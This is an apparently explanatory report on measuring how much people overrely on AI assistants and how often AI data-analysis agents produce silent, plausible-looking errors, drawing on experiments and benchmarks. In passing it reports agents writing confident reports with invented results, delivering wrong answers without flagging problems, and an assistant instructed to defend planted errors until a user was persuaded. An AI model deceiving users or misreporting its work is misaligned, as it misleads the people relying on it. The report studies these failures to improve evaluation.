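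All these measures are imprecise when the user sees too few wrong conclusions. C accepted 8 of 20 wrong conclusions, so the 95 percent confidence interval for her overreliance rate runs from about 19 to 64 percent. A's d′ is undefined because z(1) is infinite. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding half a case to each count, but that gives A a d′ of about 0.5, which suggests some skill even though A accepts everything.

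### Measures that use a first answer

Accepting a conclusion does not always mean relying on it, because the user may have reached the same conclusion on her own. Many experiments therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use a measure of how often people change sides:

switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / cases where the first answer and the advice differed

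This shows how much influence the advice had, but not whether following it was wise. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that take account of who was right. Raees and Papangelis set out the four patterns involved:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
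| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

From the number of cases in each pattern,

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

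Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which a person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always switches scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse.

RSR can be very different from the overreliance rate. Suppose a user independently made 10 of the assistant's 20 mistakes and had the right answer in the other 10 cases. She accepts the 10 mistakes they share and keeps her own answer in 8 of the other 10 cases. Her overreliance rate is 60 percent, but her RSR is 80 percent. She had already made 10 of the 12 mistakes she accepted, and urging her to trust the assistant less would not correct those.

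Schemmer's measures leave out cases where the person and the AI are both wrong. On a multiple-choice test, the person can still switch from their own wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which used law-school admission questions, counts this as overreliance because the advice could not have improved the result and the person would have learned more from working alone. Studies that use different measures can therefore report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

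For numerical conclusions, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The buyer guesses that a new roof will cost €10,000, the assistant says €16,000, and she settles on €14,500. She has moved €4,500 of the €6,000 between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 4,500 / 6,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

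To call 0.75 too high or too low, one has to know how accurate both parties are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

best weight = u² / (u² + a²)

where u is the user's typical error and a is the assistant's. With typical errors of €6,000 and €3,000, the best weight is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8, so the buyer relied on the assistant slightly too little. If the assistant's typical error were also €6,000, the best weight would be 0.5, and the same behaviour would show overreliance.

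Confidence-weighted accuracy adds how sure people are of their decisions. In one simple version, each correct decision earns the person's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and each wrong one loses it:

confidence-weighted accuracy = (total confidence in correct decisions − total confidence in wrong decisions) / number of decisions

If B is 90 percent confident in each of his 68 correct and 32 wrong decisions, he scores 0.32. If his confidence falls to 30 percent whenever he is wrong, he scores 0.52. The measure therefore rewards people who are less confident when they are wrong. But B could also raise his score from 0.32 to 0.36 by claiming to be certain every time. In this version, anyone who is right more than half the time can score higher by overstating their confidence in every decision, which is awkward for a measure meant to detect misplaced confidence.

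Asking people for a first answer, before they see the AI's advice, may itself make them more careful. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the advice. Experiments with this design may therefore understate reliance in ordinary use, where the assistant's conclusion comes first. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first answer.

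The house buyer cannot read the file, so she cannot give a meaningful first answer, and RAIR and RSR are of little use for measuring her reliance. Researchers can still measure her overreliance rate and d′, because these require only that she accept or reject conclusions that the researchers know to be true or false.

### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time on their own and 72.3 percent after seeing an AI's suggestion. The researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 73 percent, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

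Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this kind of comparison into their measure. They note that the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance can contradict each other. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to rely on it too little. Yet the same experiment may show that most of her losses come from accepting the AI's errors, which suggests that she relies on it too much. Their measure resolves the contradiction by separating how often she follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it.

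In one approach, researchers define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. They then calculate what an ideally rational person could achieve with the same information.

Suppose the 100 conclusions answer yes-or-no questions and the user had first reached the opposite answer every time. The assistant is then right in 80 cases and the user in 20. The only available clue to who is right is the quality of the scan. The assistant is right in 76 of the 80 cases with clean scans, but in only 4 of the 20 with blurred scans.

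Always following the assistant gives 80 correct decisions, more than never following it. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. A rational user would follow the assistant on clean scans and her own judgment on blurred ones, and get 76 + 16 = 92 right, which is the rational benchmark, R. The difference of 12, written Δ, is the most that combining the assistant's advice with her own judgment can add.

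For someone who follows the assistant too often or too rarely, Guo and colleagues calculate a further benchmark, Rm. It is the best score possible for a person who follows the assistant exactly as often as she does but chooses the cases perfectly. If P is her actual score,

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − P) / Δ

User C follows the assistant 80 times, which is the right number, so her reliance loss is zero. She gets 84 decisions right, so her discrimination loss is (92 − 84) / 12, or about 0.67. User D follows the assistant 90 times, 76 times when it is right and 14 times when it is wrong, and gets 82 decisions right. The best possible score for someone who follows it 90 times is 86, so D's reliance loss is (92 − 86) / 12, or 0.5, and D's discrimination loss is (86 − 82) / 12, or about 0.33.

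Users C and D do almost equally well, but D should follow the assistant less often. C already follows it the right number of times and needs to learn that it is unreliable on blurred scans. User B also follows it 80 times and makes 68 correct decisions, which gives him a discrimination loss of 2.0. A total loss above 1 means a person would have done better by adopting the baseline policy and ignoring the individual cases.

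Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In a study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that following it every time would have beaten participants' actual performance under every form of assistance, so the experiment could hardly show people and AI doing better together. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve performance further, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it in the wrong cases.

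The benchmark can be hard to estimate when every case is different, as with long documents, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on near-identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the outcomes in the data as if a rational person could have foreseen them, which sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the losses. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

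### Signs of overreliance in a conversation

Experiments with one question and one answer leave out much of how people use an assistant. A user may ask ten questions, accept half a paragraph, correct a date and adopt the assistant's framing of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues note that measures of agreement and switching rely on answers being simply right or wrong, but people often accept one part of a long text and reject another.

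In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people behave while using a chat assistant. They recruited 77 participants, aged 22 on average, from two universities and gave them an assistant based on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could search the web.

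The researchers instructed the assistant to give wrong information and to defend it if challenged. The article task had 11 planted errors and the trip task had 20, and a participant's overreliance score was the share of these left in the final text. For the survival task, the score compared how far participants' rankings were from an expert ranking with and without the assistant.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a machine-learning model to group similar ones. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed tests of consistency. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly high or low, and the researchers interpreted these groups as five patterns:

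- In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
- People with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully before starting on the article or the trip.
- In the survival task, people with high overreliance went back to the assistant's answer for each item they ranked. Others read the answer once and finished the ranking themselves.
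- In the article task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance edited particular words and sentences.
- Some people with high overreliance paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window before sending a question.

The pausing is the most surprising of these because it looks like critical thinking. Liu and colleagues found it in nine participants, all in the survival task. Some noticed that something was odd and asked the assistant about it, and one reported that after they discussed the disagreement, "it convinced me". Their questions were not verification in the sense used here, because they were asking the same assistant that had made the error.

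The results are useful clues, but they would be a poor basis for judging an individual user. Of the 54 consistent groups, 36 showed no significant link with overreliance. Each person contributed many overlapping segments that all carried the same score, so a few people's habits could look like a general pattern. The time limit may also have caused some of the copying, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Speed can also be misleading. In Spillner's experiment, final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because the quick decisions were easier.

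### When nobody knows the right answer

Separating good reliance from bad requires knowing which conclusions were right. Experimenters know because they choose questions with known answers. An organisation that uses an assistant on real work usually doesn't know, because it asks questions it can't already answer. There are four main ways to find out, all of them incomplete.

An evaluator who plants errors knows exactly what is wrong and can measure how many errors of that kind users catch, but not how often the assistant makes them. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and users who learn that someone is planting errors may become more alert. A badly designed planted error can measure something other than what the evaluator intended. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the AI's explanations. Of the participants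 who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 percent missed it. But all of them had already chosen the right answer, and the AI's suggestion agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that the test showed whether people read explanations in detail, not whether they took the task seriously.

Later outcomes provide real-world evidence of whether the assistant was right. If a bank demands repayment from the new owner, the assistant was wrong about the debts. But this evidence may take years to arrive, and some errors are never discovered. Outcomes also tend to reveal errors only in the conclusions people accepted. A buyer who decides against the house may never learn whether it had debts. In the 100-conclusion example, outcomes could at best show that 16 of the 80 conclusions B accepted were wrong, and 8 of those C accepted. They would not show how many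 of the rejected conclusions were wrong, so nobody could calculate either overreliance or underreliance.

In an independent reanalysis, a second analyst answers the same question from the original data without seeing the assistant's conclusion. This can reveal wrong joins, dropped records and misread questions. It will miss gaps in the shared data and mistakes that the analyst and the assistant both make for the same reason. Two competent analysts can also disagree because they made different defensible choices, so someone has to decide whether a disagreement reflects an error.

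Professional retranslation does the same for language. A translator works from the original passage without seeing the machine's version, and a reviewer then compares the two. Differences in wording are normal, so the reviewer should check whether they would change a reader's decision. Retranslation can catch a negation that the assistant dropped, but like backtranslation it misses skipped pages unless the translator sees the whole file. It also does not settle questions of local law.

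### A procedure for an organisation

An organisation can combine these methods to test an assistant with its own staff. The following procedure assumes that people accept or reject whole conclusions. For longer reports, evaluators can split the text into claims and treat each claim as a conclusion.

1. Define one task and one group of users, such as finding debts in foreign land registers by staff who cannot read the language. Write down what counts as a right conclusion and what each kind of mistake would cost.
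2. Draw a random sample of real cases. Have qualified people establish the right answers from the original sources before they see the assistant's conclusions. For foreign documents, this means both retranslation and subject knowledge. Keep a list of cases they cannot settle, because leaving out the hardest ones will make the assistant look better.
3. Run the version of the assistant that staff will use, with its normal settings and tools. Record its accuracy for each language and type of document.
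4. Ask the users how many conclusions in 100 they expect to be right. Subtract the measured accuracy to get their overtrust.
5. Give users a mix of right and wrong conclusions under normal working conditions, with the usual deadlines and sources of help. If they are able to judge the cases themselves, ask some of them for a first answer and show the others the conclusion immediately, to see whether the first answer changes their behaviour.
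6. Include enough errors. Measuring an overreliance rate of around 40 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 wrong conclusions, and an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time makes that many only in about 1,800 cases. Evaluators can use a larger share of wrong conclusions in the test, or plant some, but this may make users more suspicious than they would be at work. Showing the same five errors to more people doesn't solve the problem, because those five may be unusually easy or hard.
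7. Calculate overreliance, underreliance, d′ and bias, with confidence intervals. Where first answers exist, add RAIR and RSR, and the two losses that Guo and colleagues define. Then apply the rates to the real mix of cases. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and users accept 40 percent of its errors, they will act on about 20 wrong conclusions in every 1,000.
8. Choose a remedy that fits the result. If d′ is near zero, users cannot tell good conclusions from bad, and asking them to be more careful will mostly make them reject more of both. They need a better aid or a check by someone with other skills or sources. If d′ is high but they still accept too many errors, clearer information about the error rate or the cost of a mistake may be enough.
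9. In regular use, check a random sample of both accepted and rejected conclusions by independent means. Repeat the test when the provider changes the model, or when staff start using it for a new language or kind of document.

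## How often automated analyses are wrong without showing it

Whether an assistant's answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers estimate that likelihood with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A user who cannot check the answers also needs to know how many wrong answers look just like right ones, since those are the errors she will act on.

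### Error rates of current agents

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tested some of the strongest models available in September 2026. The researchers simulated one year of a food delivery company in New York City, with 81 million orders, and exported its records to a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The database leaves out some facts that the simulator holds, such as which couriers stole orders. An agent has to work these out from the records, as an analyst at a real company would, and the researchers can compare its result with the truth.

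The 210 tasks cover fraud, forecasts, budgets, accounting and promotions. The agent writes and runs code, then files a result or takes an action, such as banning accounts. The grader usually gives 0 to 100 points, based where possible on the consequences. For example, a list of banned accounts earns points for the fraud losses it prevents, minus the revenue the company loses from honest customers. A task counts as solved at 95 points or more.

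Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did the best of 14 models, solving about a third of the tasks. Nine of the 14 averaged below 35 points.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.8% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 24.8% |
| Average score | 59.5 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Finance | 90.0 | 75.6 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Dashboards | 84.6 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
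| Compliance | 81.6 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| Fraud | 66.1 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Forecasting | 35.3 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

This does not mean Opus has a 65 percent error rate, because the threshold for "solving" a task is strict. In one forecasting task, the researchers' reference solution scored 94, so an agent that matched it would not have solved the task. Forecasting tasks also lower the averages, since nobody can forecast perfectly.

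More seriously, the agents overstated how certain their forecasts were. They gave each forecast a range that should contain the true value 80 percent of the time, but across 4,553 series of forecasts, the ranges contained it only 44.8 percent of the time. A manager who trusted the ranges would expect the true value to fall outside them in one forecast out of five, when it actually did so more than half the time.

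### Most failures look like answers

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan and colleagues counted silent errors on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: 104 KramaBench questions about large collections of mixed files; 500 DA-Code tasks in data preparation, machine learning and exploratory analysis; and 450 DABStep questions about financial data. In the main comparison, every agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well below the best models. Its successor averaged only 25.4 points on Argo-Bench.

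One of the agents, DS-STAR, repeatedly checks and revises its plan as it works, but it still scored zero on 580 tasks. Yan and colleagues reviewed those runs and found that in 405 of them (69.8 percent) it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. Their own system, RADAR, made 289 such silent errors on the same tasks.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,054 | 1,054 |
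| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Silent errors for each missing result | 4.8 | 12.0 |

RADAR is clearly the better system, but a larger share of its failures are silent. When a result is missing, the user at least knows that something went wrong. DS-STAR had one missing result for about every five silent errors, and RADAR had one for every twelve.

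Users gain little by discarding the visible failures and relying on the rest. RADAR failed on 29.7 percent of tasks, counting both missing results and silent errors. If a user discards every missing result, 28.1 percent of what remains is still wrong. The true share may be higher, because Yan and colleagues audited only runs that scored zero, and a partly wrong answer can earn partial credit.

RADAR records what the agent has seen of each file and checks the agent's next step against that record. Suppose the agent filters a table column for "United States". If the agent has already listed every value in that column and found only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the filter and returns the list. If the agent has seen only part of the column, RADAR allows the filter, because the value may occur further down.

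Checks of this kind are good at catching faulty joins and other transformation errors, which affected 12.4 percent of the results delivered with DS-STAR and 3.7 percent with RADAR. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. Although a program can detect that a filter matches nothing, it can't easily identify when the user meant a different group of customers.

Knowing what the files contain seems to matter at least as much as the checks. Switching off RADAR's checks raised its silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing instead the evidence about file contents that it gathers before the analysis raised them to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made.

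### Four ways to get a plausible wrong answer

The agent may read the wrong record. In one Argo-Bench task, a marketing team wants to know whether its discount offers paid off, for members and for non-members. The agent must work out who was a member when the company sent each offer. If the bank declines a member's card, she loses her benefits after seven days, but her contract stays on record for weeks. In 24 of the failing runs, the agent used the contract dates to decide who was a member. Seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars, so a reader would have seen almost no sign of the error.

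Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got the table right, all at a very high effort setting. They reconstructed membership from the billing history and compared it with the orders on which a member had received a benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol had begun with the contract dates too, but it started again after finding 1,057 orders that its rule assigned to members but that carried no member benefit. The house buyer could face the same problem if the register still lists a mortgage that the owner has repaid.

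Reading the wrong column can also produce a plausible wrong answer. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find how much calcium a sediment core contained when a measure of dust was at its lowest, using a wetness index to break ties. The spreadsheet had several age columns with the same heading, and the agent mistook one of them for the wetness index. It first arrived at 197,141.4316 parts per million, about 5 percent below the correct figure of 207,878.8774. The agent then noticed that its tie-breaking values were ages and corrected itself before answering.

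Sometimes the agent measures the wrong quantity. One Argo-Bench task is to work out how many location reports the couriers' app sends each month. The app sends a report every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only one an hour. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 monthly totals wrong. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 added the missing reports back. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. A user who copied the totals into a budget would probably leave out that caveat. A user who asked a second or third model to confirm the answer would almost certainly get the same mistake again.

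In the dashboard tasks, agents had to publish tables with a specified structure. Of the tables that met the specification, 66.9 percent scored zero for their values. A user who checked only for the right columns would have accepted those tables too.

An agent can also pursue the wrong objective with good methods. In another family of tasks, the company wants to cut $9.6 million from its bonuses for couriers. GPT-6 Astra found the places and hours where the company had randomly withheld bonuses, estimated how couriers responded, and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it otherwise has to offer when couriers are scarce. In the simulation, Astra's plan lost $86,281 and scored 0, whereas an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions, worked out what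 the bonuses were for. Its plan saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million and scored 99.

The average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the instructions explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned the experiment. The error rate therefore depends partly on what the user knows to include. Users who don't know the business are the least able to supply this information or to see that the plan is bad.

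The last kind of failure is leaving out a required source. KramaBench's 104 tasks require 311 input files or groups of files. Zhang and colleagues searched the code that several agents had saved for commands that open those inputs. The agent smolagents, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, answered all 104 questions, but for 42 of them the search found no command that opened any of the required inputs. Zhang and colleagues' own system, which makes the agent look up any available description of a file's contents before opening it, reduced this number to 22 with the same model.

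These numbers are rough. The search can miss files that the code opens indirectly, and an agent may open a file but use it incorrectly, as when a join dropped a year of data in Yan and colleagues' tests. Even so, the fact that an agent answers every question is weak evidence that it has read what it needed.

Zhang and colleagues also classified the questions on which their system lost credit. On KramaBench, the largest group, 32 percent, involved misunderstanding the task, such as using the wrong period, population or definition. An answer with this kind of error can still be internally consistent.

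### When defensible choices lead to different conclusions

These tasks all have a right answer, but many analytical questions don't have a single one, because competent analysts can reasonably handle the data in different ways. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players.

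Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this exercise with AI agents, using the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. The agents ran on two Claude models and two Qwen models from 2025. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and rejected those with clear faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67 percent) passed.

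Results still varied widely among the runs that passed. Using the election surveys, some valid analyses found that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely, while others found the opposite. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many other variables to adjust for and whether to combine several elections. Bertran and colleagues had specified the quantity to estimate, which a typical user does not do, so results may vary even more for ordinary questions.

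The wording of the request also affected the conclusions. The researchers gave the agents five kinds of instructions, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged them to look for a significant result. Between those extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. A user who keeps asking for supporting evidence is likely to get it, though just mentioning what she expects probably does little harm.

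The audit also found plain errors. When the instructions were neutral, the auditor rejected 5 percent of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29 percent of runs by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. These rates are approximate because the auditor is one of the four language models it was judging.

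An assistant can also give different answers to the same request. Cui and Alexander (2026) made this the main question of *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave AI models 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick and asked for a routine analysis: combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and fit a line relating this rate to the number of appointments. They tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with two instruction styles and four randomness settings, running each combination ten times for a total of 480 attempts.

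Runs with identical settings produced lines with different slopes, some rising and some falling, even with the randomness setting at zero. The outputs nearly always had the right columns and data types, so their form gave no sign of the differences. Much of the variation came from small choices early in the work, such as how to sort the records and how to handle records with no organisation listed, which made up only 1.5 percent of the total.

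The conclusions varied less than the slopes did. Most runs showed no significant relationship between the two quantities, as did a human analysis of the same data, and only a few could have led a reader to report one. Cui and Alexander tested only one task and gave the models no chance to review their results and try again. Although the study is good evidence that repeated runs differ, it is a weak basis for estimating how often the differences would change a decision.

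Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, counted the decisions in 223 analyses of the football data, 204 from Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 from the original human teams. They used language models to extract each decision from the code and to group decisions that answered the same question. They found 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis, covering 317 different questions. Rebuilding the groups from the same input gave about 281 to 317 questions, mostly because the rare ones are hard to sort.

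Only 17 questions came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and had substantially different answers across them. Of all the choices, the one most closely linked to whether an analysis supported the hypothesis was how to calculate the standard errors, which express the uncertainty of an estimate. Few people outside statistics would think to ask about that. The link is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the choices at random.

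A user cannot count on the written report to reveal these choices. When Balaji and colleagues tried to recover the decisions from the agents' reports alone, they found about 64 percent of those in the code. The figure for human teams' reports was lower, about 53 percent. Some of the missing decisions were mentioned, but only vaguely. After matching code and text line by line, the researchers estimated that 7 to 9 percent of decisions appeared nowhere in the report, though this estimate roughly doubled when they used a different model for the matching.

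A user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether other defensible analyses would contradict it. Suppose that 70 percent of defensible analyses would support a conclusion and 30 percent would not. A user who asks once has a 30 percent chance of reading "no", and the report may look complete either way. If she got five independent analyses, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least two of them disagreed. Because she made none of the analytic choices herself, she has also had no chance to notice that the result depends on them.

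Repeating the question can fail to expose an error, since 46 of 47 runs missed the half-hourly location reports. Runs can agree because the answer is robust or because they all made the same mistake.

Questions with several defensible answers are a problem for two of the positions on relying without checking. A track record counts how often an assistant was right, and for these questions that may be impossible to count. Insisting on checking first has a related problem, because a second analyst's disagreement doesn't necessarily mean there was an error.

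### Faulty answer keys and rising scores

Benchmarks can make agents look worse than they are, because people write most answer keys and people misread data too. A 2026 audit by Jin and colleagues, cited by Tomitsuka and colleagues, found errors in 62.8 percent of the published reference queries for Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known benchmark for database questions, and in 52.8 percent of those for BIRD Mini-Dev, part of another such benchmark. Correcting BIRD's errors moved some agents by up to nine places in the ranking.

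The classification by Zhang and colleagues suggests the same. Besides KramaBench, they tested their system on DiscoveryBench, where an agent proposes a hypothesis that fits the data and a grader compares it with one from a published study. In about 69 percent of the DiscoveryBench questions that lost credit, the agent's answer was right or nearly right in substance but lost credit over format or scope, or because the grader failed to match it to the reference. On KramaBench the figure was 32 percent, so most failures there were real.

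A wrong answer key can also help an agent by giving it credit for repeating the annotator's mistake, so the net effect on the measured error rate is uncertain. Argo-Bench largely avoids this problem because its answers come from the simulation. Annotator mistakes therefore can't explain its low scores, although the researchers judged one of their own prompts to be underspecified.

Human experts also fall well short of a perfect score on such tasks, reaching 0.768 out of 1 on KramaBench. RADAR reached 0.738 with the stronger model GPT-5.6 Luna. If the realistic alternative to the assistant is a hurried human analyst, a high error rate in the assistant's work is not by itself a reason to prefer the human.

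Benchmark scores are rising quickly, so any error rate in a published study may be out of date by the time a user reads it. The best result on Spider 2.0-Snow rose from 23.8 percent at the benchmark's release to 96.7 percent by September 2026. On Argo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 17.3 points and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, averaged 51.8.

The headline scores also come from slow and expensive settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.9 points higher at its highest effort level than at its lowest, but at the highest level it made 82 calls to the model and cost $4.71 per task. Someone who uses a faster setting may get results closer to those of last year's assistants.

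### What a benchmark rate says about one case

A benchmark rate is the share of a particular set of tasks on which a particular system failed. A user who knows nothing else about her case can use it as a rough starting estimate of the chance of error, which is enough for some decisions. With €50,000 at stake, the house buyer's lawyer was worth hiring if the chance of error exceeded about 3.3 percent. RADAR's 28.1 percent would have to overstate her risk more than eightfold for the lawyer not to be worth hiring.

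A benchmark's overall error rate might overstate a user's risk, because people who build benchmarks tend to choose hard tasks. On DABStep, DS-STAR answered 86.1 percent of the easy questions correctly and 22.8 percent of the hard ones. If most of the user's questions resemble the easy ones, the overall error rate is far too high for her. In other respects, benchmarks understate the risk. Tomitsuka and colleagues deliberately left out old tables that contradict current ones, and the consultants who helped design the database called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. The researchers say that Argo-Bench compares agents and does not estimate how they would perform at a real company. None of these benchmarks measures how often an assistant misses a mortgage in scanned foreign deeds.

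Even on a closely matched benchmark, the average score may describe very few individual cases. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 90.0 points in finance and 35.3 in forecasting. Almost every run failed on the location reports, so a good overall score would not have protected a user there. On the courier bonuses, the outcome depended on which of two leading models the company had used. Because nothing marks a silent error, a user with only one answer can't tell whether her question is one of the easy ones.

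These findings are a strong reason not to rely on an assistant's general reputation for accuracy when the stakes are high. They are a weaker reason not to rely on its record on one narrow kind of task, which is the record a careful defender of relying on track records would ask for anyway. The findings don't show how many of these errors a check would find, so it remains unclear whether everyone with a lot to lose should insist on a check or only those whose check is likely to work.

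## Whether users can find errors in an unfamiliar analysis

A common safeguard against hidden errors is to have a person read the assistant's work before anyone acts on it. This helps only if the reader notices the mistakes. The chance that she does, which is d in the rule for when a check is worthwhile, may be low if the analysis is outside her field.

### Marketing professionals and eight flawed analyses

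Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had professional experience in programming or data science.

Participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. For each analysis, an AI model had written and run code, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had corrected where necessary so that it described the code accurately and clearly enough for a lay reader.

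Each analysis had at least one flaw. Virk and Liu call a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a poor decision.

| Question | Flaw in the analysis | Safety-critical? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model best predicts sales? | It reports accuracy in a form that is hard to interpret | Yes | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| What would maximise sales? | It adjusts a competitor's online advertising, which the company does not control | Yes | Marketing knowledge |
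| How much would sales rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200? | It tests only $1,000 | Yes | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| What drives growth over several weeks? | It ignores the delay between a cause and its effect on sales | Yes | Statistics |
| Why do sales peak on certain dates? | It ignores holidays | No | Marketing knowledge |

Participants had more encouragement to look for mistakes than most users get. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, then list any shortcomings, including missing steps. They earned $8, and the best three got another $6.

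Participants found a variety of real flaws, including many technical ones, but they found none consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one participant, and some safety-critical ones were noticed by nobody. In several cases, participants found nothing wrong and said they were satisfied.

No participant pointed out that the AI, when it looked for ways to maximise sales, stayed within the range of past values. It therefore never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Virk and Liu think that noticing this takes critical thinking rather than technical knowledge. A statistician might defend the limit, because a model fitted to past data is unreliable outside the range of that data.

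Some objections were mistaken. A real estate manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for training it, which is bad practice. The manager was close to a valid point, though, because the AI had kept only a fifth of the data for testing, or five to six weeks out of 27.

Every analysis in the survey was flawed, so the results can't show how often these readers would have rejected a sound one. The analyses also came from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so they don't show how often today's assistants make such mistakes. The finding about the readers is less likely to be out of date, because users don't become better at recognising errors when a model makes fewer of them, and the remaining errors may well be subtler.

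### Separate steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu suggested that people might have missed so much because they overlooked the AI's decisions in a block of text, or because they accepted a decision when they couldn't think of an alternative. In a second survey, 18 participants each read four analyses laid out in clearly separated steps and four that also listed two alternatives for every step.

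The separate steps clearly helped readers find only one flaw, which was that the price analysis tested only a single price. Eight of nine readers noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the analysis also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed it.

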